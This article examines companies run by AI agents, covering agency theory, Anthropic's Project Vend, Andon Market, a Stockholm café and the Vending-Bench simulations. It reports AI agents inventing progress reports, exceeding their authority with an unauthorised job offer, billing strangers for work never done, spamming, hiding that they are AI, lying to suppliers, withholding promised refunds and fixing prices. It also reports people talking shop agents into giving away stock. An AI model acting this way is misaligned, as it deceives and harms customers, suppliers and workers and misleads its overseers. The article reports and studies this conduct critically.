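# Companies run by advanced AI: operations, invention, trading, raising capital and tax avoidance as reasons to deploy early

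## What it means to let AI run a firm

An AI-run firm is a business in which artificial intelligence makes decisions that managers used to make, such as what to stock, what to charge, which product to develop, which shares to buy or how to arrange the company's taxes. The term covers firms ranging from those where a manager enters prices that a program suggests to those where software spends money on the company's bank card for days with nobody watching. Many of these issues are older than AI, because owners have long had to decide how much to delegate.

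### Why owners delegate, and what it costs them

The owner of a small shop can do all the buying alone. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) give two reasons why this stops working as a firm grows. The knowledge needed for good decisions is spread among many people and hard to pass on, and the owners may be too numerous and too unqualified to take part sensibly. So the owners delegate, giving someone else the authority to decide on the firm's behalf.

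A firm's owners could give the AI fixed rules instead of discretion, but fixed rules go out of date. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a manager told to buy raw materials at a set price. If the market falls, the company overpays. An order to buy at the lowest price works better, but it ignores the quality of the goods and a rumour that the supplier is in trouble with its regulator. A manager with discretion can take such things into account.

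A manager with discretion can also misuse it. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to serve your interests (as the principal) when you cannot see everything they do. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, split the resulting "agency costs" into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the loss that remains despite both.

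Suppose a purchasing manager favours a friend's firm, and the company overpays by $10,000 a year. The owner hires an auditor for $2,000, and the manager pays $500 for a bond that compensates the company if anyone proves fraud. The overpayment drops to $3,000 but not to zero, because the auditor cannot always tell whether a high price is justified. The agency cost is now $2,000 + $500 + $3,000 = $5,500 a year. More auditing is worthwhile only while each extra dollar spent on it saves more than a dollar.

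Large organisations also protect themselves by dividing decisions among different people. Fama and Jensen distinguish four steps: proposing an action (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation) and checking how it went (monitoring). Managers usually propose actions and carry them out, while a superior or a board approves and checks them.

Using an AI system as the manager would ease some of these problems and worsen others. Most people dislike work, so owners pay supervisors to stop them shirking. Developers can in principle build AI without that dislike, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*. But instructions to an AI system, like a contract with a manager, cannot cover every contingency. Modern training methods also leave a system's goals opaque even to its developers. In Hadfield and Koh's words, "we cannot be sure what they are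 optimizing". Bonding is harder too, because software has no savings or career to pledge.

The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a startup, HurumoAI, almost entirely with AI. According to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, the AI chief technology officer once reported in detail that mobile performance was up 40%, when no development work had taken place. Ratliff reckoned that about 10% of what the AI staff told him was invented, though this is one person's impression of one set-up. His experience suggests that false reports from AI can be harder to trace than those from human staff. An auditor who suspects a purchasing manager of favouring a friend can start with the friend's invoices, but the AI's inventions served no evident interest, so Ratliff had no obvious place to start checking. The invented claims also stayed in the system's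 memory, and the AI later recalled them as true.

### How an AI agent works

In AI the word "agent" has a narrower meaning than in economics. An AI agent is an AI model with tools (email, a browser, a bank account) and a goal, which takes many steps without anyone dictating each one. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the mechanism behind the programming agent of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The same loop can run a shop. Take an agent whose goal is to keep candles in stock:

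1. A control program sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and the record of everything so far.
2. The model replies with text. The text is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up how many candles are left.
3. The control program carries out the request and adds the result ("four left") to the record.
4. The control program sends the longer record back to the model, which may now ask to email the supplier.

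The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool.

The model only produces text. The control program carries out the actions, so an owner can set limits there. The AI company Anthropic lists the usual ones in the documentation for its agent software: the owner can block certain tools, require a person's consent for others, and cap the number of steps or the money spent on running the model. These limits work on single actions. When a person refuses a request, the model receives the refusal as another result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it is stuck.

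Memory is a weak point because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the record grows too long, the control program replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out early instructions. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep standing rules in a file that the program sends again with every request. Losing instructions hardly matters in a coding job that lasts an afternoon, but it matters in a shop, which has to follow the same rules for months.

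Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* shows the loop at work in a company. The testers gave an agent called Saul a small iPhone app with 61 users, a computer, an email address, $250 in a bank account and a payment card with another $100. The prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Over 24 hours, Saul used its tools 1,129 times. It made several good changes to the app's code and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. At the end, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and its cash had fallen from $350 to $250.50.

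### Three degrees of delegation

Saul worked without supervision because its makers set it up that way. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, stress that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort a company's agents by risk, traces them back to a ten-level engineering scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work.

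For a single business decision three degrees are enough. Say that a shop sells a candle for $20 and the wholesaler raises its price.

- **The AI advises.** It recommends $23. The label stays at $20 until the manager agrees and changes it.
- **The AI acts with human approval.** It prepares the change in the till system, and the new price takes effect once a person accepts it.
- **The AI acts alone.** It changes the price, and the manager finds out from the weekly sales figures, or from a customer.

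Set against Fama and Jensen's four steps, the degrees look like this:

| | Proposes | Accepts | Carries out | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | AI | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| AI acts with human approval | AI | Manager | AI | Manager |
| AI acts alone | AI | AI | AI | Manager, afterwards |

When the AI acts alone, it proposes, approves and carries out its own decisions. Fama and Jensen found that this works mainly in small firms whose decision-makers are also the owners, because people who stand to lose their own money need less watching. But an AI agent has no money of its own in the firm. Company law still requires directors to act with care and loyalty.

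A business can give an AI more control over some decisions than others. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna sets the prices, an employee came late to around 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal, and human staff reviewed the recommendation and held the final conversation, according to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*. By this account, Luna advised on the dismissal, although the headline describes it as acting alone.

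Human approval is also less stable than the table suggests, because people get tired of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of its programming agent let it run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 past sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users still paid attention, but they had moved from checking beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong. They interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

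That may be a reasonable way to supervise programming, where one can usually undo a mistake. It works less well for a firm when the action is a payment or an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but nearly half of the sample was software engineering, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions.

The first "AI chief executives" had far less authority than their titles suggested. In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games company, named a virtual humanoid called Tang Yu as its rotating CEO. *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise* (Cheng, 2022) reports that the AI team around Tang Yu issued nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, gave about 1,300 internal rewards and demerits, and handled 90% of leave request reviews. Some of these were real but small decisions, and the head of NetDragon's programme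 said that Tang Yu still had a long way to go before it could decide independently.

Dictador, a Polish drinks company, followed with a robot called Mika. Morris (2023) reported in *Polish spirits company appoints AI as CEO* that people at the company still made significant decisions such as hiring and firing, while Mika mostly chose artists to design bottles. Morris called the appointment a PR stunt. Skubis and Wodarski (2023), in *Humanoid Robots in Managerial Positions*, compared Mika with Tang Yu and concluded that both needed human oversight. They also credited Tang Yu with a significant rise in NetDragon's stock market value, which is hard to believe because Tang Yu handled reminders and leave requests.

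More recent plans would give AI much more control. The startup Skyfall AI intends to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and have an AI run its pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents and filing taxes.

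### What the firm stands to gain

A firm may hope for five kinds of gain from such an arrangement:

- Cheaper operations: the AI does the ordering, pricing or customer service for less than the staff cost.
- Faster invention: the AI finds a drug, a material or a better piece of software sooner than researchers would have.
- Trading profit: the AI buys and sells shares, currencies or other assets at better moments than its competitors.
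- Capital formation: the AI helps to build up the firm's money and productive assets, from profits, investors, lenders or the purchase of other companies.
- Lower tax: the AI finds a way to arrange the firm's affairs so that it owes less.

Profit from all five activities looks the same in the accounts, but it comes from different sources. Invention creates wealth most clearly, for example by producing a new drug that works. Cheaper operations mostly create wealth too. If software does $50,000 worth of bookkeeping for $5,000, then $45,000 worth of labour is free for other work, although the bookkeeper may be worse off and will not necessarily find that work. If the firm's gain instead comes from a price rise that customers cannot escape, money has only moved from the customers to the firm.

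Trading profit is mostly a transfer. When a program sells a share just before bad news arrives, its gain is the buyer's loss. Trading does help move prices towards what assets are worth and makes it easier for others to sell quickly, but the profit can far exceed the value of that service. Raising $1 million also transfers money, from investors to the firm, and wealth grows only if the firm puts the money to better use than the investors would have.

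Lower tax is the clearest transfer of the five, because the treasury loses what the firm saves, and other taxpayers or users of public services make up the difference. Fagan imagines a tax-preparation program whose owner nobody can trace, so its income goes untaxed. It could undercut an identical service that pays tax and drive it out of the market without serving customers any better. The effort spent hiding the owner is then a net loss to society.

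### External cost and early deployment

Besides moving money, a firm can impose external costs, which are harms that fall on others and never appear in the firm's own books. The textbook example is smoke from a factory chimney.

For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam.

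None of the seven agents earned any revenue. The testers lost nearly $3,200, mostly on fees for running the models. The people who opened those emails and invoices lost time and were worried, but the harm to them stayed small because Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. The agents had a crude goal and needed no human approval, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary company's agent would behave like this. It does show that an agent can harm outsiders without earning its owner any money.

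Early deployment means using a system for real decisions before anyone has established that it is reliable for that use. Reliability has to be established for each use, because an agent that programs well may still negotiate badly with suppliers. Early deployment is not always a mistake, since some faults appear only in real use and a trial with a few hundred dollars is a cheap way to find them.

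Firms that wait to give AI more autonomy also forgo its benefits. Anthropic, which sells such systems, argues that its models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only about one in a thousand stretches of work in Anthropic's programming agent ran longer than roughly 42 minutes. But METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate, which few owners would accept from a purchasing manager, and it comes from tests where failure had no real consequences.

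How reliable an AI agent needs to be depends on who bears the loss when it fails. An owner who would bear the whole loss from a bad order has reason to test the agent first. That reason is weaker when other people would bear part of the loss, and weaker still when a rival may take the firm's customers during testing.

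## Two real shops run by AI: Project Vend and Andon Market

Anthropic first tested an AI shopkeeper in its own San Francisco office, where the company itself would bear most of the losses from any mistakes. In this experiment, Project Vend, one of its Claude models ran a small shop for the staff. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, built the equipment and stocked the shelves. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop to the public, Andon Market, with an AI agent in charge of the stock, prices and employees.

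### Phase one: losing money on tungsten

The office shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the goods, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers on Slack, the staff's messaging program. It kept notes on its cash to make up for its limited memory. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers, but Andon Labs staff played the only wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

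Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two. Anthropic also reports that it refused orders for sensitive items. It was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius could have made $85, but it only promised to keep the request in mind. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

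The sharpest loss came from tungsten cubes, small and very heavy blocks of metal that one employee had requested as a joke. Other people wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without any research, bought a lot of cubes and offered them for less than it had paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although one employee estimated that they made up 99% of its customers. Suppose a snack cost the shop $1.60 and normally sold for $2. With the discount it would sell for $1.50, and the shop would lose ten cents on nearly every sale. When the employee explained the problem, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

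Anthropic suspected that the cause was training models like Claude to be helpful assistants, which leads them to grant requests that a shopkeeper should refuse. The company also blamed poor tools and weak memory, and expected to improve both. It added that firms will not need an AI manager to be perfect before they adopt it, only competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases.

In an episode that remains unexplained, Claudius described a conversation on 31 March 2025 with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which someone had told it that the confusion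 was an April Fool's joke.

### Phase two: better tools and an AI boss

The shop described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) did much better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a database of customers and suppliers, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also collect payment before placing an order. It still could not pay for anything itself, so every purchase needed human approval. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and Anthropic added machines in New York and London.

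Claudius also got a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, Seymour Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and declared that all financial decisions needed its approval. It also gave the quarter's revenue so far as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

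After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 10% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $1, while a refund costs $10, so fewer discounts don't show that the shop was giving away less money. Anthropic concluded that the business may have made money despite its chief executive.

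A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom goods. Many sold at a decent profit, and the most popular was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Even some of the tungsten cubes made money, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to etch them in-house.

### Why a checklist helped more than a manager

One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but they were realistic.

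Adding a chief executive follows Fama and Jensen's advice that one party should propose a decision and another approve it. That only protects the firm if the second party catches mistakes that the first one misses. The chief executive, Seymour Cash, ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. If Claudius proposes 20 unwise discounts in a month, a manager who recognises four in five will stop 16 of them, but one with exactly the same weakness as Claudius will find all 20 reasonable. The supplier's price, by contrast, comes from outside the model and isn't affected by its tendency to please customers.

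The two agents sometimes chatted all night, and their conversations drifted from sales to "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic gave them firmer instructions. Clothius fitted in better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job, which left Claudius free to sell food and drink.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm them, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, with no clear break between the phases. Its employees were also getting tired of haggling, so discounts may have fallen partly because fewer people asked for them.

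### An onion contract, a job offer and a false election

Better pricing would not have prevented some of the other failures in phase two, such as one in which the agents did not know the law. An engineer proposed to buy a lot of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions on the market in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. At a market price of $0.80, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. The Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. Neither agent mentioned the law, but another employee did, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal.

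Claudius also tried to hire someone, which it had no authority to do. When an employee told it that people were taking goods from the fridge without paying, Claudius asked that employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

In the third case, an employee deceived Claudius during a staff vote on a name for the new chief executive, claiming that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed this without any evidence. When the same employee proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic's team had to take the post back for Seymour Cash.

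The owner of such a shop would need a different safeguard for each of these. A lawyer or a list of forbidden deals might have caught the onion deal. The job offer is harder to prevent because Claudius needed no special tool to make it. Even without the company's bank card, an agent that talks to people can make promises in ordinary text that they may rely on.

Deception is a problem for any AI shopkeeper that deals with the public. Customers' messages go into the same record as the owner's instructions, and the model has to judge which are reliable. Anthropic's employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price and persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run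 Store* (2026).

Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and the people in both offices were trying to cause trouble for fun. Ordinary customers would try to manipulate the agent less often, though a few would have more to gain. Collecting payment before ordering is a good defence because it works even when the agent believes a false story.

### Andon Market: an AI with human staff

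By 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy for the best models, according to its launch post for Andon Market, copied in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company took a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. It gave its agent, Luna, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Andon Market opened on 1 April, selling books, candles, games and branded clothing.

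Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The calls lasted five to 15 minutes, and some applicants got an offer after just one. Luna did not always say that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked on the missing picture, Luna replied that it had no face. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* quotes Luna as saying it left this out of the job listing because it would "likely deter good applicants". Leaving it out helps the shop fill its posts, but applicants who aren't told can't decide whether they want to work for an AI.

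Luna also set pay $2 an hour lower for the women than for the man it hired, according to Success. A gap among so few employees is weak evidence of how the model would treat women in general, but an ordinary employer would still have to justify it.

Andon Labs legally employs the workers, guarantees their pay and reviews decisions about them. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. A monitoring program also compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026), which draws on the German magazine Spiegel, reports that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for compliance themselves.

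Some of Luna's mistakes resembled those of Claudius. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. It also kept buying candles, according to the headline of SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). NDTV reported that it forgot to schedule staff and the shop stayed closed for three days. Unlike Claudius, which had charged too little, Luna sometimes charged too much. It priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, though the book normally costs $25.

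In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy a pair of mugs. Customers pay by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline that day and the clerk was not authorised to take money. The purchase took about two weeks of emails and failed payment links, and the mugs arrived broken.

How much of the shop Luna runs is unclear. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. An AI's report on its own work is weak evidence, as the invented progress reports at HurumoAI showed. A clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, in remarks that Slashdot quotes, that the job is almost like running the store himself alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the sales floor. Luna has also repeatedly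 mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager because it is flexible about time off.

### Twenty-seven late arrivals

Under Luna's staff handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Business Today reports about 23 late shifts, but that figure appears to be the total number of shifts. Across the shop, etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning. The Next Web says that Luna did issue warnings over several months, which is hard to reconcile with that count and with The Star's description of Luna routinely forgiving lateness.

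Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its policies and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended parting ways only after that prompt. Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026 as the first by an AI boss that it knew of, and admitted that it had needed to remind Luna to act. LobsterBlog, citing TIME magazine, describes stronger prompting: Luna first recommended a formal warning and moved to dismissal only after a person made the desired outcome clear. In both accounts, people started the process, accepted Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

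Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner. He took the episode as a sign that AI managers are not more ruthless than human ones. But leniency gives employees little security when it comes from forgetting a rule. The employee was told for months that being late was fine, then lost the job under a policy the manager had forgotten.

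Andon Labs later replayed the case with seven leading models. The most advanced ones also chose to dismiss the employee, while weaker ones hesitated. The replay does not show whether any of them would have noticed the problem without a reminder. In July another employee said they would be half an hour late and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, recorded "no issue".

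The Star reports that Luna used Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, while The Next Web reports Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both may be right for different months, since KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders planned to switch to better models as they came out. The shop's results therefore can't be attributed to any one model.

### The Stockholm café and the people outside it

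Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by another agent, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

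The owner pays for unwanted napkins, but other mistakes took up the time of people outside the café. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. It also applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, enclosing a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back for revision. Willison, a software developer, objects in a blog post on the café (2026) that suppliers and police officers never agreed to take part in the experiment, and argues that a person should check any action that affects outsiders.

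These burdens on other people are small, and human café owners also send orders by mistake. But an agent can write another email with almost no effort, while every recipient has to spend time reading it. Requiring human approval would shift some of that work back to the company that benefits from the agent. By May the café had taken in just over $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

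### Where Andon Market's money went

Andon Market had $61,186 of its $100,000 left in September 2026, according to LobsterBlog. Rounder figures in etailment and in the SFGate report that Slashdot quotes agree with this. Luna had therefore used up about $39,000 in five months. A claim that the shop was already $62,000 down in August doesn't fit these figures, and probably confuses the money left with the money lost.

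The shop had taken in about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day. Luna had estimated in April that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even.

Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of its models. Etailment does not make clear whether this came out of Luna's budget. If it did, the rest of the business used up only about $19,000. If Andon Labs paid it separately, the shop used up $39,000 before AI costs and $59,000 with them. The $20,000 figure may be too low, because SFGate's reporter found that revenue lagged far behind the cost of the AI.

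Neither total can be complete. With $100,000 to start, $20,000 in sales and $61,000 left, Luna's account can have paid out at most about $59,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and a single clerk working 40 hours a week at $20 an hour would have cost about $17,000 more. The AI brings the bill to about $75,000 before any stock, so Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs from other funds. However, some of the money Luna spent went on goods that haven't sold yet.

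The shop therefore loses money on any interpretation, partly because its goods are poorly chosen. SFGate's reporter found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought the stock looked like a pile of joke Christmas presents. A cheaper model would reduce the losses but would not bring in customers. The AI costs $4,000 a month, enough to pay for much of a human manager's time, and the shop still needs clerks and supervision from Andon Labs.

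### Could a person have done better?

Petersson told Fortune that he did not think people could run the vending machine much better than the AI. This may be nearly true of pricing and buying in the later months of Project Vend, since an office fridge can earn only a limited amount and the machines seldom had a losing week by then. But people restocked the shelves, approved the purchases and stepped in when the agents got into trouble. A human manager would also have been unlikely to give away the whole stock because reporters asked. Anthropic did not run a similar shop under a human manager for comparison.

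Andon Labs has a commercial reason to make the comparison. *Andon Labs*, its page on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September 2026 the company opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company by itself. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the startup. Still, the founders have been open about many of the shop's failures, and in April they called Luna's forecast of a profit within three months unlikely.

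Petersson likes how Luna treats its employees, but he has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. An owner who wants better results than Andon Market's may therefore be tempted to choose a less considerate agent.

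## Vending-Bench: what AI managers do when told only to make money

The tests that compare ruthless AI managers with considerate ones use simulated businesses, so no real customer loses money. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and scores it on its bank balance after one simulated year.

### One machine for one year

The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email and moves the delivered goods from a storeroom into the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the simulation stops early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs made the test this long to see whether a model can keep running a business competently.

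The company also included problems it had seen with its real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or promise one thing and deliver another. Deliveries come late, reliable wholesalers go out of business, and customers write to demand refunds.

The instructions make profit the main goal and tell the agent that only its final bank balance counts. Most owners would also want their manager to obey the law and keep customers, so these instructions are narrower than an ordinary manager's. But real agents have received similar ones. Saul, for example, was told only to grow its business as much as possible.

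Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, compares three new models with two earlier leaders.| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | Elon Musk's AI company | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

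Models have improved quickly. Grok 4.3, an earlier model, lost nearly all of its starting money and finished with $35. But each model's average comes from only five or six runs, so small gaps mean little. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of the older Opus 4.7, for example, while the leaderboard lists a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's score.

The balances also leave out what Andon Labs paid to run the models. One simulated year cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

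All of these scores may be far below what is possible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Astra's balance is a quarter of that. An ordinary shopkeeper might earn much less than $63,000, though.

### Rivals at the same site

In a second version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run their own machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. Customers almost always pick the cheapest option.

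Competition costs the agents a good deal of money. When the three new models met in four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, which is 27% less than it earned alone. Grok 4.7 earned 25% less and Opus 5.5 12% less. The agents could win some of this back by forming a cartel, an explicit agreement among competitors to fix prices or divide a market. Cartels are illegal in most countries because the extra profit comes from customers. (Pricing programs can also keep prices high without exchanging any messages, but in the Arena the agents wrote their proposals down.)

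Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in the July 2026 games. Each agent went by a human name. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the agents knew that their rivals were AI but not which model was behind which name.

In one game Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. A bottle cost $1.50, so the agreement would secure a profit of 65 cents on each sale. To see why it collapsed, suppose that customers buy 90 bottles of water a day and always choose the cheapest:

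1. All three agents charge $2.15 and sell 30 bottles each. Each earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day.
2. As soon as the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. It now sells all 90 bottles and earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60, while the others earn nothing. In the actual game, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.
3. The next day Opus 5 went down to $2.14 too. The two now sell 45 bottles each and earn $28.80. Kimi K3 earns nothing if it still charges $2.15.
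4. Sol complained to the simulation's management. It demanded that the management intervene and fine or disqualify Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

Cutting its price by one cent nearly triples Sol's profit for a day. If Kimi K3 also drops to $2.14, each agent is back to selling 30 bottles and earns $19.20, and each has as much reason to cut another cent as before. The cuts can continue until the price is close to $1.50.

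Management never stepped in, and every complaint got the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). This lack of enforcement makes the test a weaker forecast, because members of a real cartel risk heavy fines. However, TechRepublic argues that many companies have complaints channels that are just as useless.

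Opus 5 broke 11 such truces over the July games, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up products. Under that law the agreement itself is the offence, so breaking it would not have been a defence.

### From unpaid refunds to plausible deniability

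Anthropic's models had behaved like this for months. Opus 4.6 led the test with about $8,000 when Andon Labs first reported on its conduct. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successes and put the savings at hundreds of dollars.

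That review appears in a summary on the website Claude World, which also describes how Opus 4.6 treated its suppliers. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. In fact it had bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It got a 40% price cut by lying. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its own competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

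Andon Labs found similar conduct in two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Its report on the next model, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", where "alignment" means how well a model's conduct matches what people want from it. The testers found no instance of the earlier models' deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often.

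One of Opus 4.8's cartels lasted. The model raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". Opus 5 broke its agreements more often, but customers paid less whenever an agent undercut an agreed price. The number of broken truces is therefore a better measure of how far rivals can trust an agent than of how much it harms the public.

Opus 4.8 also turned down some deals, apparently to avoid a penalty. It declined to collude with one rival because that was "risky and probably against the rules". An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than a short-term gain. A working complaints channel might have restrained Opus 4.8, but only where it expected someone to find out.

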